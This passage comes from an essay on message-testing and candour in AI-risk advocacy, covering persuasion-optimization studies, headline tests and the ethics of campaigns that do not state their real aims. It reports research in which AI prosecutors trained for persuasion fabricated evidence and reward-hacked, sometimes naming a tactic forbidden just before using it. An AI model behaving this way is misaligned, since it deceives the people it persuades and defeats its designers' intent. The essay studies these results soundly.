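| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. The judge's three readings of the untrained model's pitches ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the rise may come from variation in the judge's readings. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable, because false claims almost tripled and the judge's readings hardly varied.

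Llama's posts, by contrast, became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also repeated the study with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose again, but false claims in campaign statements did not rise on average. Training for popularity can therefore make messages less accurate, but it does not always do so.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect under more pressure to persuade. The study used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. One AI played the prosecutor and another the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so anything it added was invented. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor only for raising the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

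Against a stubborn juror, the prosecutor made about one invented claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 rounds of training. In the smaller of the two main models, the average increase in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventions. Wei and colleagues treat this as a case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score at the expense of what its designers wanted. The selection model describes the same problem, with pull as the score and A as what an honest group wants.

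Both the juror and the judge that flagged invented claims were copies of the same AI, and human jurors might be harder to fool. A group choosing among 18 lines also applies far less pressure than 100 rounds of training. The closest equivalent to that training is a copywriter who sees which lines won each month and writes more like them. Over several years, that copywriter might learn to overstate the danger without deciding to. The AI prosecutors became worse at recognising invented claims during training, but nobody knows whether the same happens to copywriters.

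### Hand-written headlines and real readers

Editors at the website Upworthy often had to draft 25 headlines for a story. They chose the most promising, usually about four, and showed them at random to visitors to see which got the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results from 2013 to 2015. It excluded tests that did not compare headlines, which left 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines.

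Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, yet for a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. The competing headlines described the same story, so the events themselves cannot explain the difference. The absolute effect was small: with an average click rate of 1.39%, a negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. But a site that chooses the more negative headline thousands of times will look gloomier than its stories are.

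Newsrooms and social media may then add to the effect. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes headline tests as part of a longer process in which editors favour dramatic and negative events and ranking algorithms intensify that preference. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds a similar preference in what people share. A warning about AI could likewise go through several rounds of selection, first in the group's own test, which is the only round the group controls, then in a newspaper, and then among people who share it.

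An AI risk group could test its messages as Upworthy did, but Upworthy measured clicks, not persuasion. Clicks measure curiosity, and a reader may click on a headline without believing it. Robertson and colleagues also did not check whether the headlines were accurate, and a negative word is often accurate for a bad event. In one winning headline, the writer said only that they had guessed which one a girl would pick and felt crushed anyway. The headline gave almost no information about the story, so it misled nobody about it. A group that chose its advertisements by clicks might get many lines like this.

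Some of the findings suggest that testing does not always reward alarm. Words associated with fear slightly lowered the click rate and words associated with anger had no clear effect, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted that both would increase clicks. Moral language also slightly lowered the click rate, while sad words and simpler headlines did slightly better than average. A campaign that writes only frightening lines, assuming they will win, may never find out that a plainer one does better.

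### When variants cost almost nothing

Testing messages on people is expensive, which limits how many can be compared. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for political campaigns, showing each of 18 messages to 500 people costs $22,500. Doing the same for 1,000 messages costs $1.25 million. AI can write 1,000 variants cheaply, and AI respondents can rate them.

Jones and Bergen foresaw this combination in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). They compared the feedback available to AI systems with the tests that marketers run on slogans, and described "digital focus groups" in which an AI simulates different parts of the population. A small group that could not afford a large survey might use one to test thousands of lines in an afternoon.

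AI is already highly persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with elite competitive debaters, professional fundraisers and other people. The AI changed people's opinions more than the debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. It was also more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Charities and advocacy groups therefore have a reason to use it.

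The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. In the first experiment, it wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A one-sentence advertisement leaves little room for this advantage, so a line written by AI may be no more persuasive than one written by a skilled person. AI changes such advertisements more by letting a group try more lines, which raises D in the selection model.

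Simulated respondents can be useful for predicting how people will respond. El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript by Luke Hewitt and others, in which GPT-4's predictions for 476 effects from 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results. When El and Zou tested the trained model's product descriptions on people, participants preferred them in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the gain in simulation. But predicting which of many different experiments had large effects is easier than ranking 18 similar sentences about AI, and preferring a product description is different from changing a political opinion.

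A simulated audience may also rate a message highly for reasons that no human shares. El and Zou acknowledge that it might favour text in its own style. Suppose these quirks form a third part of a message's apparent pull, independent of A and D and with the same spread. The best of 1,000 messages would then have about 1.9 points of each part, so a third of its apparent pull would have no effect on real people, while the misleading part would remain. Real readers may also know facts that expose a false claim, which is why El and Zou suggest that training on human feedback might reduce the problem.

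Testing a thousand variants also makes it more likely that misleading messages will get past the accuracy check. If one draft in five is badly misleading and a reviewer misses one in ten of these, usually none will get through from a set of 18 drafts, but about 20 will from a set of 1,000. A test that rewards persuasion will then tend to rank those messages near the top. A group that uses AI to generate variants therefore needs to check the finalists again, more closely, or test fewer messages.

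### Checking facts before the test

An outside reviewer should check every message before anyone sees a score, because staff who have just seen a message win by four points have a reason to defend it. Staff then never learn how well a rejected message scored.

Wei and colleagues compared several ways of keeping their AI prosecutors honest, and the results suggest that a reviewer needs the power to reject messages. Giving the prosecutors definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% to 14% at first, but the improvement faded as training continued. In its written reasoning, the AI sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden just before using it. Prosecutors trained to recognise fabrications could spot them almost perfectly, but still used forbidden tactics about as often as before. In El and Zou's study, misleading claims also became more common in most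 cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

The prosecutors improved much more when the researchers subtracted 0.3 points from their score for each forbidden tactic. The number of forbidden tactics fell by more than half, but the prosecutors also gained much less persuasive power than they had without the penalty. An honest copywriter may take instructions more seriously than an AI model does. Still, a group that only reminds its staff to be accurate, and then rewards them for winning support, has set up its work much like the versions that failed.

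The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than it reduced factual distortion. Distortion is also harder for a campaign's reviewer to catch, because a true sentence, like the one about shutdown scripts, can still mislead readers.

### Scoring understanding beside persuasion

A group can use the same survey to measure support and to find out how many readers a message misleads. After each message, it could ask readers one question about the most likely misunderstanding. For a story about one death, the question might be how common such deaths are. People who saw no message would answer it too, for comparison.

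Suppose 10% of people who have read neither of two messages hold a mistaken belief. The first message raises support by seven points, and 35% of its readers hold the belief afterwards. The second raises support by six points, and 12% of its readers hold the belief afterwards. A group that measures only support will pick the first message for its one-point advantage, although it misleads about a quarter of its readers. A group that also measures the belief can choose the second message and give up one point of support.

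The group must also decide how to combine the scores. It could lower a message's score for each misled reader, as Wei and colleagues did for each forbidden tactic, but a very persuasive message could still win despite misleading many people. To prevent this, the group could set a fixed limit in advance, such as rejecting any message that increases the mistaken belief by more than five points, however much support it gains.

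Enforcing a limit that strict takes a fairly large sample. Asking 100 people about each of 18 messages would cost $4,500 at $2.50 per response, but the margin of error on each answer would be up to ten points. A sample of that size is enough to catch a message that misleads a quarter of its readers, but not one that misleads a twentieth. The group could run this check on all 18 messages and then test the two or three finalists on many more people.

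### Publishing the messages that lost

Outsiders usually see only the winning message, so they cannot tell what the group gave up by choosing it. If the group publishes every message with its scores, outsiders can see whether a clearer or more careful version lost by a small margin. They can also test all the messages for comprehension themselves to check whether the winning ones mislead readers more than the losing ones.

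The Upworthy archive records clicks for losing headlines as well as winners, and Robertson and colleagues needed both to measure the effect of negative words. The archive's managers released the data in stages, so the researchers had to develop their predictions on a small part of it and register them before they could see the rest. This kept them from choosing hypotheses to fit the results. Because the predictions were registered, readers can see that the ones about fear and anger failed.

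Publication would give a campaign's opponents a list of arguments that work, and a newspaper could quote a rejected line as though the group had used it. The group could reduce both problems by waiting until the campaign is over, but the public would then learn about a misleading choice too late to discount it.

Even a complete list of tested messages can leave out some of the selection. Upworthy's editors discarded most of their 25 drafts before the test, and the archive does not include those drafts. To let outsiders judge its accuracy filter, an AI risk group would also have to publish each line its reviewer rejected and the reason.

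## Leading with jobs and children in order to limit extinction risk

A group can check every message for accuracy, publish all its scores and still leave its audience unaware of why it is campaigning. Suppose its staff founded the group because they think AI could kill everyone. They read the Seismic ranking, in which existential risk came last, and decide to campaign about children instead. Everything they say about children is true, but they never mention the danger that worries them most.

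### From chatbots to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend something close to this. They begin with polls in which most people favour strong rules on AI but rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They argue that lobbyists and officials largely decide issues the public ranks low, and that in the United States these people currently favour fast development. They conclude that lawmakers will act against the industry only if the public comes to care more about AI, and they think the issues of jobs and children can bring this about.

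Trippenbach and colleagues expect many groups with different complaints to put pressure on lawmakers, which they call "policy demand". The resulting rules may reach further than any one complaint. For example, outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for AI companies, and transparency rules that protect whistleblowers. Once a government has inspectors and auditors for one danger, it can use them against others, including catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting agenda. They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not as a prediction.

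Trippenbach and colleagues say the plan could fail if lawmakers settle for age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without improving the government's ability to oversee AI. It could also fail if companies organise against the campaign and dismiss it as moral panic or regulatory overreach. The researchers say campaigners would have to keep pushing after their first success and present each harm as a sign that AI needs general oversight, though nobody has tested whether this works.

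The four measures would not help equally against catastrophe. Whistleblower protection could cover an engineer who reports that a model tried to escape just as well as it covers one who reports unsafe advice to teenagers. Safety tests are more specific, since checking how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager reveals little about whether it would resist being shut down. Liability may help least, because it makes companies pay the people they harm. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be alive to bring a claim. A campaign could therefore win everything it publicly asked for and barely reduce the danger its staff fear most.

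So even a campaigner who cares only about results can't choose a theme from the ranking alone. Suppose a campaign about children has a 40% chance of winning a law, and one in four such laws would do much to prevent catastrophe. The campaign then has a 10% chance of winning a useful law. Suppose a campaign about extinction has only a 12% chance of winning a law, but nine in ten such laws would be useful. Its chance of winning a useful law is about 11%. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

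### Three campaigners

Suppose three campaigners, Anna, Ben and Carol, fear that AI will cause human extinction. They hand out a leaflet about the lawsuit alleging that a chatbot contributed to Adam Raine's suicide. In it, they report what researchers know about how common such deaths are and ask readers to support a law requiring independent tests of AI models before release.

Anna worries about teenagers as well as extinction, and she adds a sentence to her copies of the leaflet: "We also think future AI could kill everyone, and these tests would help prevent that." Ben worries about both too but leaves the sentence out because it did badly in a survey. Carol thinks chatbots are a minor problem that parents can handle, and she uses the leaflet only because it wins support for the tests.

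Some philosophers define manipulation by hidden intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield, who holds that they obscure their intentions so they can deny them. The table compares this view with the accounts from earlier sections.

| Account | Anna | Ben | Carol |
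|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intentions (Belohrad, Whitfield) | Not manipulative | Unclear, since the purpose he shows is real but is not his only one | Manipulative |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Not manipulative | Manipulative if he wants readers to misunderstand his aims | Manipulative if she wants readers to misunderstand her aims or to worry about chatbots more than she thinks they should |
| Bad reasons disguised as good (Mills) | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative if she thinks the deaths do not justify the law |
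| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on why she chose the leaflet | Depends on why he chose it | Depends on why she chose it |
| Opinions that would not survive the best evidence (Zaller) | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

For Mills, whether Carol manipulates her readers depends on what she thinks of her own argument. If she believes such deaths are too rare to justify the law, she is offering readers a reason she considers bad, and she also breaks Dowding's rule against appealing to reasons the speaker does not accept. But she may believe the deaths give parents a good reason to support the law, even though they are not what moves her, just as an estate agent who hates running can honestly tell a runner that a house is next to a park. Carol would then mislead readers only about her own motives.

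Klenk thinks people can manipulate openly, so on his account Anna could still be manipulative despite her extra sentence. If she leads with teenagers only because that opening scores best, she is as indifferent to reasons as the others. Ben could avoid being manipulative if he chose the leaflet because it best explains why the tests are needed.

By Zaller's standard, the content of the law matters more than the campaigner's motives. If the tests check how models talk to distressed teenagers, a mother who supports the law for that reason would probably still support it after learning what Carol really wants. But if the tests check only whether models can escape their developers' control, she has supported a law that does nothing about her worry. Ben and Anna could also mislead her in this way. A critic of any such campaign should first check whether the law would do what the advertisement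 implies.

The Seismic strategy is closest to Ben's case. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the harms to workers and children as real, and they have published their wider aim, but few people who see an advertisement will read their paper. Whether leaving that aim out of the advertisement misleads those people depends on what they assume. If PauseAI handed out Ben's leaflet, readers could tell its larger goal from its name, but if his group were called Parents for Safer Chatbots, they would naturally assume that it would be satisfied once chatbots were safe.

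Ben could find out by asking 100 readers what they think his group wants. If 80 say it wants only to protect teenagers and he changes nothing, he can't call the misunderstanding an accident. Choosing not to ask may not excuse him either. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, argues that people can manipulate through recklessness, when they try to get others to do something without taking enough care over how they do it.

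Ben may owe some people more openness than others. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A passer-by who takes a leaflet expects to learn little about Ben's motives, but someone who volunteers for six months or makes a large donation has a stronger claim to know what the work is for. So does a lawmaker deciding whether to sponsor the bill. Ben's group could leave extinction out of a 30-second advertisement and still tell volunteers, large donors and lawmakers about it.

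ControlAI, a campaign group that now speaks openly about extinction, has been accused of behaving like Carol in an earlier campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), an essay by Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it was misleading. He asked how serious the commenter thought ControlAI believed deepfakes to be, and how serious the campaign had made them look. He said he could understand the complaint if the gap was large.

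Alfour's test is sensible and close to Noggle's account, but outsiders can see only what the campaign said. A group could let outsiders apply the test by publishing its staff's views before a campaign begins, including how they rank the danger the campaign warns about against other dangers.

### The case for candour

People who favour candour think Ben should add Anna's sentence, or begin with it. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, Leahy and Gabe criticise people who privately want to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most tasks) but publicly support only weaker measures they consider feasible. They argue that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably misleads people, whatever your intentions.

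One reader objected that most people would call this misleading, or at most a lie by omission. The reader is probably right about the word, but Leahy and Gabe's practical complaint does not depend on it. When they called for a halt, people repeatedly told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. If ten experts fear extinction and nine talk in public only about jobs, the one who talks about extinction looks like a crank. A former Conjecture employee who took part in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue prompted by the essay, agreed that when people leave their beliefs unstated, it is harder for others to be honest. But this participant thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words and, after moving to Washington, had become more sympathetic to people who work with government.

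Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks candour also works better. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of a belief, and then treat the belief as shameful. He adds that a weak demand can make a grave warning less believable. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He says people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so the request looks "fishy".

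The California legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have succeeded. Soares concluded that the message had failed, because politicians were talking about competition with China and about rules that protect established companies, as if AI were an ordinary industry. He admits that the events fit both views and could not settle the disagreement.

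Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the famous strangers they emailed replied. Praise for a book from people who agreed to consider it is also weak evidence of how the public would respond to a single sentence. Soares could be right about his readers without contradicting the Seismic ranking, which is based on survey respondents.

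Soares also describes a dinner where other guests, whom he had encouraged to speak their minds, told an elected official that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and might begin in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged their listener, but we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

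ControlAI offers more systematic evidence. Alfour reports that it has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 have supported its campaign, which mentions extinction. A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about 5% of the 650 members. Most of the others sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence.

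These signatures are good evidence against the claim that lawmakers refuse to hear about extinction. They do not show that leading with extinction works better than leading with children, because ControlAI had no comparison group. It could test this by choosing at random which danger each email to a lawmaker mentions first, then counting the meetings, signatures and speeches that follow.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that one warning of mass death, the 1983 film *The Day After*, did influence both public opinion and policy. The film showed the effects of a nuclear war, and they think it succeeded because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, incidents such as the Hugging Face attack may already have made the October 2025 ranking out of date.

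Another argument for candour does not depend on how effective candour is. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* said that plain statements leave listeners free to agree or disagree, because the speaker trusts the idea to be persuasive on its own. Anna's readers can examine the argument that actually moves her and tell her if they find a mistake, whereas Ben's can examine only the one he chose for them.

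### One law, several reasons

Coalition-builders reply that people can support the same law for different reasons. A cyclist may want a lower speed limit for safety and a shopkeeper for quiet, and neither deceives anyone by mentioning only one reason. A reader of Leahy and Gabe's essay argued similarly that someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere.

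Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that candour about extinction also has a political downside. It says protests against future superintelligence can rally only so many people, at least for now. The article followed a violent attack that people in AI safety condemned and some other critics of AI celebrated. It suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. This is one writer's interpretation of one event, but a survey that tests messages would miss this danger because it doesn't record what frightened people do a year later.

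The coalition-builders are right that nobody has to campaign on the danger they fear most. This justifies what Anna does, and what Ben does if his readers don't misunderstand what he wants. It can also justify what Carol does if she thinks the deaths are a good reason for parents to support the law and is open about having a different reason herself. But it doesn't justify her offering a reason she thinks is bad.

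Different reasons can also split a coalition. Suppose lawmakers offer to set age limits for chatbots if the campaign drops its demand for safety tests. A parents' group might accept, because age limits would solve most of its problem, but a group that fears extinction would want to refuse. Age limits are one of the shallow measures that Trippenbach and colleagues warn about, but they are shallow only to someone worried about more than children. If the parents knew their ally's aims, the two groups could agree in advance on which parts of the bill to defend. Otherwise the parents may learn only during the final negotiations that their ally had a different goal.

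Instead, the parents' group could campaign about children, a trade union about jobs and the third group about extinction, all in support of the same bill. Lawmakers would still hear from many constituencies, as the Seismic strategy requires, and voters could see who wants the bill and why. The group that fears extinction would have to stop using the most popular theme as its own and find allies who really care about it.

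### Whether the stakes excuse manipulation

Carol might admit that she manipulates people but say that the danger justifies it. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* wrote that politics at present requires "some degree of deception or at least complicity with bias".

Carol's argument is stronger with numbers. About eight billion people are alive, so if her campaign lowers the chance of extinction by one-thousandth of a percentage point, it saves 80,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Misleading some readers about a leaflet seems a small wrong in comparison.

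Few philosophers would reject her argument on the ground that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Forbidding this seems as unreasonable as Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong.

Philosophers disagree about why the interrogator may do it. On one view, manipulation always counts against an action, but saving many lives can outweigh it. On another, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and in situations where the presumption disappears, manipulation is not wrong. Baron combines these views, so she could say that a bluff in a game is not wrong, because the presumption does not hold there, while other manipulation remains wrong unless something more important outweighs it.

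Carol's readers have not agreed to play a game, so on Baron's view she needs something that outweighs the wrong, such as a great harm she cannot prevent in a less wrongful way. She would have to test both leaflets and show that Anna's would not do nearly as well. If Anna's extra sentence lowers support by two points but the law would pass anyway, the size of the danger does not excuse leaving the sentence out.

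Carol's situation also differs from the interrogator's. He knows there is a bomb and that his prisoner planted it, and he will soon find out whether the prisoner told him the truth. Carol's readers have done nothing wrong and are entitled to decide which laws to support, and she may never learn whether her campaign helped.

Anyone with a sincere and alarming belief can use the same argument. MIRI's article quotes U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance, who worried that if the United States paused AI development and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." An official who was certain of this could use Carol's arithmetic to justify hiding evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases could do the same by counting the people who would die during a delay.

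Carol can reply that those people are mistaken and she is not, and that an argument isn't invalid just because people misuse it. Both replies are fair, but they show that sincerity and high stakes are not enough to excuse manipulation, since her opponents have them too. This objection is logical and doesn't depend on experimental evidence.

Her argument also assumes that she is right about the danger, but surveys of experts and forecasters have produced very different estimates of the chance of extinction. This uncertainty does not by itself defeat her arithmetic. If she thinks her campaign has only a one-in-ten chance of having the effect she expects, and would otherwise do nothing, she can still claim to save an expected 8,000 lives.

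The calculation is much less reliable if the campaign might also make things worse. The law might drive AI development to less careful companies, or a failed campaign might make lawmakers less willing to try again. Suppose the campaign is 51% likely to lower the chance of extinction by one-thousandth of a percentage point and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount. The expected gain falls from 80,000 lives to 1,600. If the probabilities are reversed, the campaign has an expected loss of 1,600 lives.

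Nobody can judge the effects of a political campaign that precisely. Professionals did barely better than chance at the much easier task of predicting which messages would persuade people. Honest campaigners are also uncertain about their campaigns' effects, but their readers can challenge their real reasons. Carol has hidden hers, so she is less likely to hear about a mistake in them.

She also risks losing the trust she will need for later warnings. Suppose her leaflet raises support by five points, but support would fall by 20 points if people discovered her motives. On average, she loses support if the chance of discovery is above 25%. Discovery seems quite likely, since people who worry about AI often debate strategy on public forums and a well-funded opponent has good reason to read them. Carol might reply that she expects disaster within three years and has no time to worry about her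 reputation. But she may need people to believe a more urgent warning within those three years, perhaps after a serious incident.

The evidence on trust is indirect. In the experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, vague reassurance reduced trust in health authorities, but nobody told participants that a campaigner had hidden her motives. Researchers could test Carol's case by showing people her leaflet, telling a random half of them why she wrote it, and then showing everyone a warning about extinction from the same group. Others could read Anna's leaflet before the same warning. The results would show how much less people believe the warning when they learn Carol's motives, and whether Anna avoids that loss by stating hers at the start.
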